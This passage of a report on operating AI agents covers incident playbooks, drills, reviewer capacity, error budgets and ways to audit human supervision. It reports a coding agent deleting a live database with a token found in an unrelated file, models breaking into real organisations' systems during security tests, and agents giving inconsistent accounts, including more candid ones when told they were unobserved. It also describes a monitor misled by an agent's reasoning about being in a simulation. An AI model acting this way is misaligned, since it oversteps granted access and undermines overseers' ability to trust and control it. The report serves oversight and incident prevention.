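A successful rerun is weak evidence that the problem is gone. If an agent mishandles a certain kind of case 5% of the time, it still has a 36% chance of getting through 20 independent reruns without a mistake. Staff would need 59 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, or 299 if the failure occurs 1% of the time. They should do all reruns in a test copy, because a rerun with live tools could pay the customer a third time.

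An agent's own account of what went wrong is also unreliable. After Claude models reached real companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic questioned one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, about the possible harm. Its answers were inconsistent, and it was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Investigators should therefore treat an agent's explanation only as a lead.

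### Continuing the work by hand

Customers still expect refunds while the agent is off. AWS lists six things every manual fallback procedure should contain. The entries for the refund desk are illustrative.

| Required content | At the refund desk |
|---|---|
| Trigger conditions | Anyone has stopped the refund agent, or it has been unavailable for 15 minutes |
| Step-by-step manual instructions | How to find the order, work out the refund, check for earlier payments and pay through the bank's own website |
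| Access credentials | Clerks' own bank logins, which do not depend on the agent |
| Escalation contacts, with backups | Two names each for the incident lead, the agent owner and the bank |
| Expected completion times | Ten minutes per refund |
| Criteria for returning to automation | The agent has passed its tests and the owner has approved the restart in writing |

AWS says the usual mistake is to keep the procedure on a system that fails along with the agent. Staff on call should have offline copies. AWS also warns against manual procedures that only one or two people can carry out, which is a danger at a refund desk where clerks no longer work out refunds themselves.

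Even skilled clerks may not keep up. If the agent normally pays 400 refunds a day and six clerks working eight hours can pay only 288 by hand, the backlog grows by 112 a day. The playbook should therefore state which refunds to pay first, perhaps the oldest and those for customers in hardship, and include a message for everyone else. Otherwise clerks may skip the check for earlier payments to save time, and make duplicate payments themselves.

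### Restoring, notifying and reviewing

A repair can cause a new fault. Telling the agent not to pay when the payment history is blank would address the duplicate refunds, but the agent might then refuse customers who have never had a refund, because their history may be blank too. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend rerunning a standing set of tests that covers both ordinary cases and attacks after every fix. Once the agent passes, the owner can restart it and require approval for every refund on the first day. Clerks also have to record the refunds they paid by hand, or the agent will pay them again.

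Although notification comes late in the list, staff should call the bank within minutes because it may be able to hold payments. Customers who received two payments need a clear message about whether to return one. Meghnagi and colleagues advise working out in advance which reporting laws apply to each system, including the EU's data-protection law and its cybersecurity rules for essential services and finance. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents falls on providers of high-risk systems, so it probably does not cover the refund agent. But if the agent also emailed order details to the wrong people, data-protection law could apply, and a clerk should not have to decide alone whether it does.

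The review should look for more than one cause. Telukunta and colleagues classified publicly documented failures of agents in live use and found that 82% involved more than one of four layers: the single agent, groups of agents, human supervision and the operation of the whole fleet. Public cases may be more dramatic than typical ones, but the duplicate refunds also had more than one cause. They required a broken tool, an agent that misread a blank page and a monitor with no alert for repeat payments. If the retailer repaired only the tool, another blank page could lead to the same failure.

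*Tenets of SRE* (Treynor Sloss, 2017), an account of how Google runs its services, recommends a written review of every significant incident. Reviews of incidents that did not trigger an alert are especially valuable because they probably reveal gaps in monitoring.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. Crane, the founder, wrote the next day that the agent had a problem with its credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also allowed deletions. The hosting company, Railway, deleted the volume without asking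 for confirmation.

The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held live customer data, and its backups appeared to have been deleted too. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, so newer customers were in the billing system but missing from the database.

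Crane's account is the fullest, but it predates the recovery. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side, which is that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable and that Railway recovered all the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying on Sunday that Railway's chief executive restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out. Yet Crane had publicly messaged the chief executive on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and the post quotes a reply. The accounts don't explain why the recovery took until Sunday.

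| Problem | What could have changed it |
|---|---|
| The agent found a token that could delete live data | Narrower permissions only |
| The deletion took nine seconds and needed no confirmation | Narrower permissions, or a delay built into Railway's system; no supervisor could have reacted in time |
| Nobody at PocketOS knew whether usable backups existed | A playbook that required a separate backup and a practice restoration |
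| Recovery took about two days | A playbook with a tested emergency contact at Railway |
| Rental firms had no booking records on Saturday | A playbook with a daily export of upcoming bookings |

Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating one did not make that option obvious. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website. After the incident, it extended this to deletions made through the route the agent had used, which protects even customers who have no playbook.

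A playbook could still have made the weekend much easier for the rental firms. The deletion would have happened anyway, but they could have worked from Friday's export while Railway restored the data. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, according to Leib, and most small companies can't count on that much attention when they need their supplier to respond.

Crane also published the agent's list of the rules it had broken, which the post calls a confession. The deletion request and the token's permissions are better evidence, and both companies agree on those. The confession also did not help establish whether the data still existed, which was the most urgent question that weekend.

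### What Anthropic learned from its test incidents

In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's public products, and the company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Any company that tests agents could make the same mistakes in checking, noticing and responding.

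Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had confirmed that the environment was sealed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks testers to verify this before every evaluation and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no access may be false. Testers must also confirm that each task is possible, since an agent given an impossible task tends to look for other routes. A retailer that trains staff on a test copy of its refund agent has the same problem on a smaller scale, so before each session someone should try to send $1 from the test copy to the company's own account and confirm that the payment fails.

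Anthropic was also slow to notice its incidents. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic started looking in July, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. The earliest of the three cases it found dated from April, and the two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a group of records that its search of about 141,000 test runs had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The retailer should likewise assume that its first list of duplicate refunds is incomplete, and search again in a different way.

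One of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the most serious incident even if it had been running. The monitor was an AI model that read the agent's reasoning along with its actions. The reasoning repeatedly described the surroundings as simulated, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. An alert on repeat payments should therefore count payments and ignore the agent's notes.

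Anthropic responded quickly in some respects, halting all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it first saw suspicious records, and identifying three incidents the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July, after a weekend. Its public report of 30 July described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour by the models, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned with bias and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied so heavily on their stated beliefs. A company that has to notify people quickly can avoid this mistake by reporting what the agent did and explaining the reasons later.

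In the January incident, the model had been unable to abort its task before it broke into other organisations' systems. Agents therefore need a working way to give up and call a person. The refund agent could have a tool that puts the case on hold and alerts a clerk. Anthropic has arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate all four incidents.

### Do written procedures and rehearsal help?

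The best evidence for written procedures comes from surgery. In *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (2013), Arriaga and colleagues put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Each team handled a randomly chosen half of its scenarios with checklists and the rest from memory. Teams missed 6% of critical steps with checklists and 23% without, and every team did better with them.

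Like agent incidents, surgical crises are rare for any one person and require fast teamwork. In both, people can forget a critical step, such as giving a drug or revoking a login. But medical research already supported the steps in the surgical checklists, whereas nobody has tested most steps in an agent playbook. The trial also counted missed steps in simulations, so it did not show how many patients would have survived. The trial supports having a checklist, but a retailer shouldn't expect the same reduction in missed steps.

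Other trials found smaller benefits. In *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids*, having aids available cut the share of failed steps by 9 percentage points. Teams that used the aids failed on 43% of steps, compared with 60% for teams without them, but the teams that chose to use them may have been better anyway.

In *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, Dryver, Knutsson and colleagues (2021) ran 100 simulations with 347 staff at Swedish primary care centres. Access to checklists shortened the time to only one of ten treatments. The bigger problem was unfamiliar equipment. Staff used an adrenaline injector wrongly on 28 of 37 occasions, and some teams could not find the glucose. A clerk who has never opened the bank's own website will have similar trouble, even with good instructions.

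Rehearsal may help staff respond faster. In the study by Dryver and colleagues, the median time to give oxygen fell from 186 seconds in the first scenario to 96 in the second, after staff had received feedback and a chance to practise with their own equipment. Rehearsal may not explain the whole gain, because the two scenarios involved different emergencies and the study had no comparison group without practice.

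Treynor Sloss reports that engineers at Google made repairs roughly three times as fast with playbooks as when they improvised. This figure is based on the company's own experience, without published data, and concerns specialist engineers repairing services they know well. A retailer's staff may gain less, or perhaps more if they currently have no plan. Faster repair also wouldn't have changed what happened in the first nine seconds of the PocketOS incident.

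Rees (2020), in *Why I Hate Our Playbooks*, complains that engineers who are afraid of leaving something out write documents too long to search or maintain. The retailer's incident playbook should therefore open with one page on how to stop the agent and whom to call, and put the restoration details later.

### A drill for the refund desk

AWS recommends talking through the procedure every three months and carrying it out in a test environment every six months. It gives no evidence for those intervals, but they are a reasonable start. The following drill takes about two hours, including the debrief. A clerk, the monitor, the agent owner, the incident lead and a backup lead take part. The auditor keeps time, and a facilitator plays everyone outside the company. The timing targets are illustrative.

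| When | Injected event | Sound response | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The test copy pays a duplicate refund of $120 every 30 seconds, and no alert sounds | Someone notices and stops the agent | 10 minutes |
| At the stop | The incident lead does not answer the phone | The monitor calls the backup lead | 3 minutes |
| 5 minutes after the stop | Queued payments are still going out | The backup lead disables the agent's login and calls the bank | 5 minutes |
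| 10 minutes after | The agent's notes state that it checked every payment history | The monitor compares the notes with what the tool returned | 10 minutes |
| 20 minutes after | The online playbook becomes unavailable | A clerk finds the printed copy and pays a refund by hand | 15 minutes |
| 40 minutes after | One affected case reruns correctly, and a manager asks for a restart | The owner refuses until the agent has passed all its tests | Before any restart |
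| 50 minutes after | A customer reports receiving someone else's order details | The team saves the email and calls the privacy officer | 10 minutes |

The first target depends on how much loss the retailer can accept. Two duplicate payments a minute would cost it $2,400 in ten minutes. If that is too much, the retailer needs a faster alert or a limit on how quickly the agent can pay, since urging the monitor to concentrate harder is unlikely to be enough. Real incidents will probably take longer to notice than simulated ones, because people expect errors during a drill.

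Some drills should be false alarms. For example, the facilitator might simulate a surge of refunds that turns out to come from a product recall. Stopping the agent is still a sound decision if the clerk could not have known about the recall, and the facilitator should tell the group so. Staff who are criticized for an unnecessary stop in a drill will hesitate in a real incident, even if the policy gives them the authority to stop the agent.

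The debrief starts immediately afterwards, while people still remember what they saw. The auditor reads out the times, and each participant explains what was on their screen and why their action seemed right. If the monitor took 18 minutes to notice the duplicates because the totals update only every 15 minutes, the remedy is to update the totals more often. A reprimand would only teach the monitor to keep quiet about the next problem.

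The written record should name roles instead of people, and managers should not use it in appraisals. This protection covers honest mistakes, including embarrassing ones, but not altering a log or hiding a payment. Anthropic described its July review as blameless and planned its fixes as if it alone were responsible, although a partner had built the test environment. The retailer can do the same when its lookup tool comes from a supplier, because it can change its own alerts and permissions without waiting for the supplier to accept fault.

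Each problem is then assigned to a named person with a deadline. The next drill repeats whichever event the team handled worst, with different details and, if possible, different people in the main roles.

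## Calculating a safe operating speed

In the refund-desk drill, a slower agent would have paid out less money before anyone stopped it. Speed also determines how long reviewers can spend on each case. The safe operating speed is therefore the lower of two limits. The review limit is the number of actions a day that the available staff can check properly. The stopping limit is the fastest rate at which an agent can act without doing more than a tolerable amount of damage before somebody stops it. The figures for the retailer below are illustrative.

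### The review limit

Suppose the retailer has given its agent more work, and the agent now takes 900 actions a day that change something, such as issuing refunds, cancelling orders and changing delivery addresses. The playbook sorts these actions by risk, and 10% of them need approval. Of those 90 approvals, 30 are large refunds that take seven minutes each and 60 are simpler requests that take two and a half, so the average is four minutes. Staff also read a 5% sample of the other 810 actions, spending three minutes on each.

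| Work | Calculation | Time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 90 × 4 minutes | 360 minutes |
| Samples | 810 × 5% × 3 minutes | About 122 minutes |
| Total | | About 482 minutes, or 8 hours |

The retailer needs three reviewers to cover eight hours of review a day. After breaks, handovers, practice and other duties, a reviewer may have only five effective hours, and the retailer should plan to fill about 70% of them. That leaves three and a half hours of review per person. Eight divided by three and a half is 2.3, which rounds up to three.

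The 70% figure comes from research on people who control several vehicles at once. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. The exact threshold may differ at a refund desk, but reviewers there also need slack because requests arrive unevenly, and a long queue will tempt them to hurry. In a standard queueing model with one reviewer, random arrivals and reviews that average four minutes, a request waits about 9 minutes when the reviewer is busy 70% of the time, 36 minutes at 90% and 76 minutes at 95%.

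At 70%, three reviewers have 630 minutes a day between them. The average agent action needs 0.535 minutes of review, because most need none. The review limit is therefore 630 ÷ 0.535, or about 1,180 actions a day.

Suppose managers double the agent's output to 1,800 actions without adding staff. The work grows to 16 hours a day, but the reviewers have only ten and a half. If they shorten every review by the same proportion, the average time per approval falls from 4 minutes to about 2.6. If they keep the samples at three minutes each, it falls to about 2.2. They could not catch up even by working without slack, since three people have only 15 effective hours. The daily report might still show that staff had approved every large refund, but not that they had stopped opening the payment history.

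Several of these assumptions are guesses until the retailer measures them, and some matter much more than others.

| Changed assumption | Review work for 900 actions | Reviewers needed | Limit with three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 hours | 3 | 1,180 actions a day |
| 20% of actions need approval | 13.8 hours | 4 | 685 |
| An approval takes 7 minutes | 12.5 hours | 4 | 755 |
| Staff sample 10% of the rest | 10.1 hours | 3 | 940 |
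| Reviewers are busy 85% of the time | 8.0 hours | 2 | 1,430 |
| One of the three is ill | 8.0 hours | 3 | 785 |

The share of actions that need approval affects the limit most, so an agent owner under pressure can raise the calculated limit simply by reclassifying actions as safe. It is also easy to forget to plan for illness, which has its own row in the table. When one reviewer is sick, the agent's normal 900 actions exceed the limit, and the retailer has to find a qualified substitute or slow the agent down that day.

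### The stopping limit

Suppose that noticing and halting a failure takes six minutes, and that the retailer can tolerate at most 20 wrong actions. The agent may then take 20 ÷ 6, or about 3.3, such actions a minute. More generally:

*maximum rate = tolerable wrong actions ÷ (minutes to notice and stop × share of actions that are wrong)*

The figure of 3.3 assumes that every action goes wrong during the failure. If only one in five does, the limit rises to almost 17 actions a minute. But a partial failure is harder to notice, and if it takes 30 minutes to spot instead of six, the limit falls back to 3.3.

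The tolerable number of wrong actions should be based on the money lost and the harm to customers. At $120 each, 20 duplicate refunds cost $2,400, and the agent owner should be willing to defend that figure to the finance director. The six-minute halt time should be measured in unannounced drills and include the time it takes for totals to update and queued payments to stop. Using one of the slower results is safer than using the average, because at 3.3 actions a minute, a failure that takes 15 minutes to halt produces 50 wrong actions.

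The limit applies to the combined actions of all copies of an agent that could share a fault, so ten copies on the same model may each take only one action every three minutes. It also applies to bursts, which a daily average hides. An agent that takes 900 actions in eight hours averages fewer than two a minute, but it might take ten a minute for an hour while clearing Monday's backlog. The retailer therefore needs its payment system to hold back a fourth payment in any one minute.

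For some actions, such as the PocketOS deletion, no speed is slow enough. They belong in the playbook's "needs approval" or "forbidden" group.

The stopping limit of 3.3 actions a minute comes to 1,600 over an eight-hour day. With three reviewers, the review limit is lower, at 1,180, so it sets the safe speed. The doubled output of 1,800 exceeds both limits. A fourth reviewer would raise the review limit to 1,570. A fifth would raise it to 1,960, but the agent still could not safely exceed 1,600, so the retailer would do better to spend the money on a faster alert. If staff could halt a failure in four minutes, the stopping limit would rise to 2,400 actions a day.

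### How many agents one person can watch

These calculations count actions. Managers more often ask how many agents to give each person, and robotics researchers proposed a way to estimate that in 2003. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, which they call its neglect tolerance. They compare this with the effort of each interaction, usually measured as time. The result is the fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate effectively:

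*fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time*

If an agent can run for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of help, the fan-out is 30 ÷ 3, or ten agents. A person with ten such agents would be busy every minute of the day. Keeping the person busy 70% of the time would reduce the number to seven.

Seven is probably still too many, for reasons that Olsen and Goodrich give. Interaction takes longer as the number of robots grows, because the operator has to choose which one to help and then work out what it was doing. They suspect that this catching up is the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. They also warn that a robot can appear to be making good progress towards its target while heading into a dead end. Similarly, an agent that closes cases quickly may be paying the wrong people, and then nobody can tell when its neglect time has run out.

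Cummings and Mitchell added the time that vehicles spend waiting for the operator:

*fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

An average wait of three minutes cuts the retailer's capacity from ten agents to five and a half. Agents wait partly because the operator is busy elsewhere and partly because the operator has not noticed that they need help. To measure both kinds of waiting, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. Failure to notice accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the operators' software.

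The 36% cut was for the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. The 67% cut was for a version that predicted busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. Operators focused so much on improving the future schedule that they overlooked drones that needed help immediately. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. Still, a retailer should test a new dashboard before assuming it lets one monitor watch more agents.

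Low average workloads can also be misleading. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten of its robots would keep a shared operator busy between 8.5% and 31% of the time, depending on the task, but cautions that these averages give no upper limit on how many alerts arrive at once or how long a robot waits. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), earlier tests with simulated search robots found diminishing returns after about eight robots per person, and the researchers expected that number to depend heavily on the task. *FleetScape* (2026) used the formula to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones and then tested how pilots coped with each. It is sensible to use the formula this way, for a first estimate that a trial can correct.

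### What several agents do to their supervisor

The closest recent evidence on AI agents comes from programmers. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers at their research organisation who ran several coding agents at once. Eight usually ran three. The developers' personal maximums ranged from three to eight, apart from one who sent small, isolated tasks to 20 agents in the cloud. Developers failed to notice when agents had stalled or were waiting for an answer, and forgot which agent was doing what. One who ran five or six at a time was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

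The researchers then built a planning screen and dashboard and tested it with 16 developers. Developers using it completed tasks 63% faster, supervised about one more agent at peak, and found it easier to keep track. However, they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent. The tasks were short, and the control ratings do not measure how many errors developers missed. On this evidence, the dashboard raised throughput without making the agents' work easier to judge.

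*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Most said that agents reduced their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did this more often. Similarly, a retailer that times its approvers on large refunds could be wrong to assume that they take equal care with address changes.

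A survey of 1,488 US workers across many occupations supports the same conclusion. The survey, reported in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), asked about mental fatigue from using or monitoring AI. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI had experienced it, and people who oversaw several agents or used several tools were most at risk. Particle News' *AI brain fry emerges as oversight of multiple AI tools hits a productivity ceiling* adds that people who did a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue than those who did little. Respondents felt more productive with each added tool up to three, and less productive beyond that.

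These are correlations between self-reports, and people with demanding jobs may both oversee more AI and feel more tired. Tools also differ from agents. I would start with three agents per person if each needs regular instructions, then add one at a time while checking that the person still catches errors. A monitor who only watches totals and alerts may manage many more. The number of agents hardly matters for approvers, because their workload depends on how many requests arrive.

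### Error budgets and the CASE proposal

Both speed limits rest on estimates made in advance. An error budget instead adjusts an agent's freedom according to the mistakes it makes. The idea comes from software operations, where teams accept that no service is perfect and agree on a target. If a service should handle 99.9% of a million monthly requests correctly, its budget is 1,000 failures a month. Developers can release new features until the budget is used up, and then they stop releasing and work on reliability. People who want speed and people who want stability can therefore agree on a rule before a dispute arises.

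In August 2026, Telukunta and colleagues proposed in the CASE framework to apply this to agents' decisions. Their first equation sets the budget:

*B = (1 − SLO) × N*

Here *N* is the number of decisions in a period, and *SLO*, short for service-level objective, is the share of them that should be acceptable. Bad decisions include actions based on invented information, actions outside the agent's permitted scope, policy breaches and cost overruns, as well as ordinary failures. The second equation ties autonomy to whatever is left:

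*a(t) = g(B_remaining(t))*

The agent's autonomy at time *t* is *a(t)*, and *g* is any rule for setting it under which a larger remaining budget never leads to less autonomy. The company may give the agent more freedom while plenty of the budget remains, and it returns decisions to people as the budget runs down. When the budget reaches zero, all expansion stops.

The retailer's agent takes 18,000 actions in a month of 20 working days. With a target of 99.5%, its budget is 90 bad decisions. CASE does not specify *g*, so the retailer has to choose its own steps, perhaps these:

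| Budget left | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| More than 45 | Pay up to $200 without approval; the owner may consider a higher limit |
| 1 to 45 | Pay up to $100 without approval |
| None | Pay nothing without approval until the next month |

Such a rule interacts with both speed limits. One failure that produces 20 wrong actions uses up more than a fifth of the month's budget. Reducing the agent's autonomy also gives reviewers more work. If the $100 limit doubles the share of actions that need approval, three reviewers can handle only 685 actions a day. If every action needed a four-minute approval, they could handle fewer than 160. The agent therefore has to slow down when its autonomy is reduced, or the reviewers will rush when it is making the most mistakes.

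Measuring errors is a bigger problem. Software can log most failed requests, but someone has to check a refund to discover that it went to the wrong person. The budget then depends on the supervision it is meant to control. If tired reviewers miss more errors, more of the budget appears to remain, and the rule gives the agent more freedom.

Even careful reviewers can miss a rise in errors because they see only a small sample. The retailer's staff read about 810 unapproved actions a month. If one in 200 is wrong, they should find about four errors. If the error rate doubles, they should find about eight, but there is a 9% chance that they will find four or fewer. The retailer should therefore estimate total errors by scaling up from the sample, and wait for several good months before it expands the agent's autonomy. It can tighten the rule after one bad week, because unnecessary caution does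 less harm than unwarranted autonomy. It should also count a serious error as more than one, since a wrong $900 refund does more harm than a misworded email.

There is no direct evidence yet that the CASE rule works. Telukunta and colleagues classified 62 public failures, examined the documentation of 22 tools and scored 35 companies' deployments, but none of these three studies compares agents whose autonomy follows an error budget with agents whose autonomy does not. The researchers also draw on their experience of running agents in large companies, but acknowledge that this shows the framework is feasible, not that it would work generally. The equations are a clear way to write down a policy, but a company that adopts them is running an experiment and should keep records accordingly.

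### What happens when output outruns review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses company records to study 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it into the product. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44 a month, up from 21. The paper attributes a gain of roughly 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI but cannot establish how much of the rest came from AI use.

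The firm's volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

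Because the total also tripled, these shares imply that roughly nine times as many changes went without any human review. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers at this firm seem to have kept up about the same number of thorough reviews and approved the extra changes with little visible scrutiny, or left them to software. The retailer's calculation above assumed instead that overloaded staff would shorten every review equally.

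Yet the share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and it suggests that automated review may have caught some of the problems people no longer looked for. He and colleagues do not claim more than this. They did not measure incidents or how hard the code had become to maintain, and a team can leave a defect in place for months without reversing anything. The firm also had unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories, which probably made it a favourable case.

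Faros, which sells software for measuring and managing engineering work, gives a much worse picture in its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026). It analysed two years of data from 22,000 developers and compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Incidents per pull request rose by 243%, monthly incidents by 58% and bugs per developer by 54%. The number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31%, which is a relative increase, not the share of changes that went unreviewed.

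The two studies' results may differ partly because they measured different things. Faros counted incidents and bugs, while He and colleagues counted reversals, so both could be right if AI-written code causes problems that engineers repair without reversing the original change. Faros also counts an automated review as a review, so by its definition many of the changes that no person checked at the firm He and colleagues studied would count as reviewed.

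The methods differ too. He and colleagues estimated the effect of AI on output by comparing developers with their coworkers in the same months, but their figures on review are simple trends for the whole firm. Faros compared earlier and later periods without a control group, so anything else that changed over those two years could have affected its results. It also left out measures that had no statistically significant correlation with AI use. Its incident figures are hard to reconcile. If incidents per change more than tripled while each developer merged 16% more changes, monthly incidents should have roughly quadrupled, but they rose by 58%. The figures may come from different sets of companies. Faros also has a commercial interest in worrying managers about problems that its product can measure.

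I give more weight to He and colleagues, because their methods are easier to check and the company took no part in the analysis. However, they studied only one firm, and their result on reversals is weak evidence about incidents. Each study found that output grew faster than people's capacity to review it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a related pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI. For contributors the paper calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

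If nobody reviews the cases at a refund desk, the retailer will not see a rise in reversals, however many payments are wrong. It should therefore report the number of unreviewed actions alongside the agent's output, and reward speed only when it stays within the lower of the two limits.

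## Checking whether supervision still works

The agent owner needs evidence of how well staff review actions, which a count of unreviewed actions does not provide. Most of what software records automatically is ambiguous. An approver can open a case, leave it on the screen for four minutes and click "pay" without comparing any figures.

### Six measures and how they mislead

IMDA suggests tracking supervisors' response times and their override rate, which is the share of reviewed agent actions that they reject or modify. It warns that a low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, and that short response times may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues would worry if reviews became shorter while the approval rate stayed the same, or if reviews took no longer when the agent's work became more complex. They also propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more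 information when the stakes rise. At the refund desk, that could mean checking whether approvers open the customer's earlier claims more often when the refund is $900 than when it is $210.

| Measure | Worrying change | Harmless explanation | How to improve the figure without reviewing better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Falls | The agent makes fewer mistakes | Refuse a few sound refunds |
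| Review time | Falls, or stays flat as cases get harder | Approvers have more practice or a better screen | Leave cases open while doing something else |
| Requests for evidence | Fall for large refunds | The screen now shows the records automatically | Open every record without reading it |
| Time to stop | Rises | The last drill was harder | Stop the agent at every oddity |
| Errors found by later audit | Rise | The auditor has become more thorough | Give the auditor easy cases |
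| Catches of planted errors | Fall | Chance, or harder planted errors | Learn to recognise the planted cases |

The first three measures take little effort to collect because the software already logs them, but they don't show whether people noticed a problem. In the spacecraft experiments, some students opened every relevant reading and still could not say what the readings showed. Time to stop is more informative, but a retailer that runs a few unannounced drills a year gets only a few results. A later audit examines real decisions, but an auditor who waits for complaints will miss most overpayments, because customers who receive too much money seldom complain.

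Looking for reviewers who differ from the norm, as IMDA suggests, can also mislead. If two approvers refuse 1% of requests and a third refuses 7%, the third may be the only one who still opens the payment history.

### When the override rate falls from 6% to 2%

Suppose the retailer's approvers handle 1,800 requests a month, and their override rate falls from 6% in March to 2% in September. The agent owner would like to believe that the agent has improved. But if approvers never reject sound proposals, the rate depends on two things:

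*override rate = share of proposals that are wrong × share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch*

In March, 7.5% of proposals were wrong and reviewers caught 80% of those, so they caught errors in 6% of all proposals. At least three different situations in September would produce a figure of 2%.

| | March | September, better agent | September, tired reviewers | September, some of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
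| Wrong proposals | 135 | 45 | 135 | 72 |
| Caught | 108 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Approved by mistake | 27 | 9 | 99 | 36 |
| Override rate | 6% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Expected catches of 20 planted errors | 16 | 16 | 5 | 10 |
| Wrong proposals in a random 200 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 8 |

In the last column, the agent makes just over half as many mistakes as in March, but more mistakes get through because reviewers now catch only half of them. An owner who looked only at the override rate would probably reward the team and raise the agent's limits.

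An auditor can tell these situations apart by planting errors, because the auditor knows how many there are. Approvers who still catch 16 out of 20 are probably as careful as they were in March, so the agent has probably improved. If they catch five, the agent may be no better than before. Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous command worked the same way, since the researchers knew that every tester should have refused it.

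Independent re-review uses real cases instead. The auditor draws 200 of the month's proposals at random, including those that approvers rejected, and decides each one without seeing the approver's decision. In all three versions of September, approvers will have overridden about four of the 200. They caught four out of five wrong proposals if the auditor finds five, but four out of 15 if the auditor finds 15.

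At four minutes a case, this takes about 13 hours a month. It can uncover kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, but 5 or 15 real errors are a small sample. The calculation also assumes that the auditor finds every error. If the auditor and the approvers all misread the same returns policy, they will all miss the resulting errors, and the catch rate will look better than it is. The retailer should use both methods, because planted errors produce more evidence per hour but only about known kinds of failure.

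The owner should also check whether the mix of cases has changed. If the retailer lowered its approval limit from $200 to $100 in July, many small, simple refunds would have entered the queue, and the override rate could have fallen even if neither the agent nor the reviewers had changed.

### What 17 out of 20 can show

If an approver catches 17 of 20 planted errors in a month, the catch rate is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 64% to 95%. The approver could be missing anywhere from one in twenty wrong refunds to about a third of them.

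Small monthly changes therefore deserve little attention. An approver whose true catch rate is 85% will catch 14 or fewer of 20 about 7% of the time. If the retailer tests three approvers every month, it should expect two or three such results a year by chance alone. Combining the three approvers' results helps, because 51 catches out of 60 gives an interval of about 74% to 92%, which is precise enough to judge the desk as a whole but not to rank individual approvers.

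Planting more errors would give a more precise result but take more review time. Planting twenty a month for each of three approvers already adds about 3% to the queue, or four hours of review. The retailer can instead combine each approver's results over a quarter, but it will then notice a decline later.

### Why people miss rare errors

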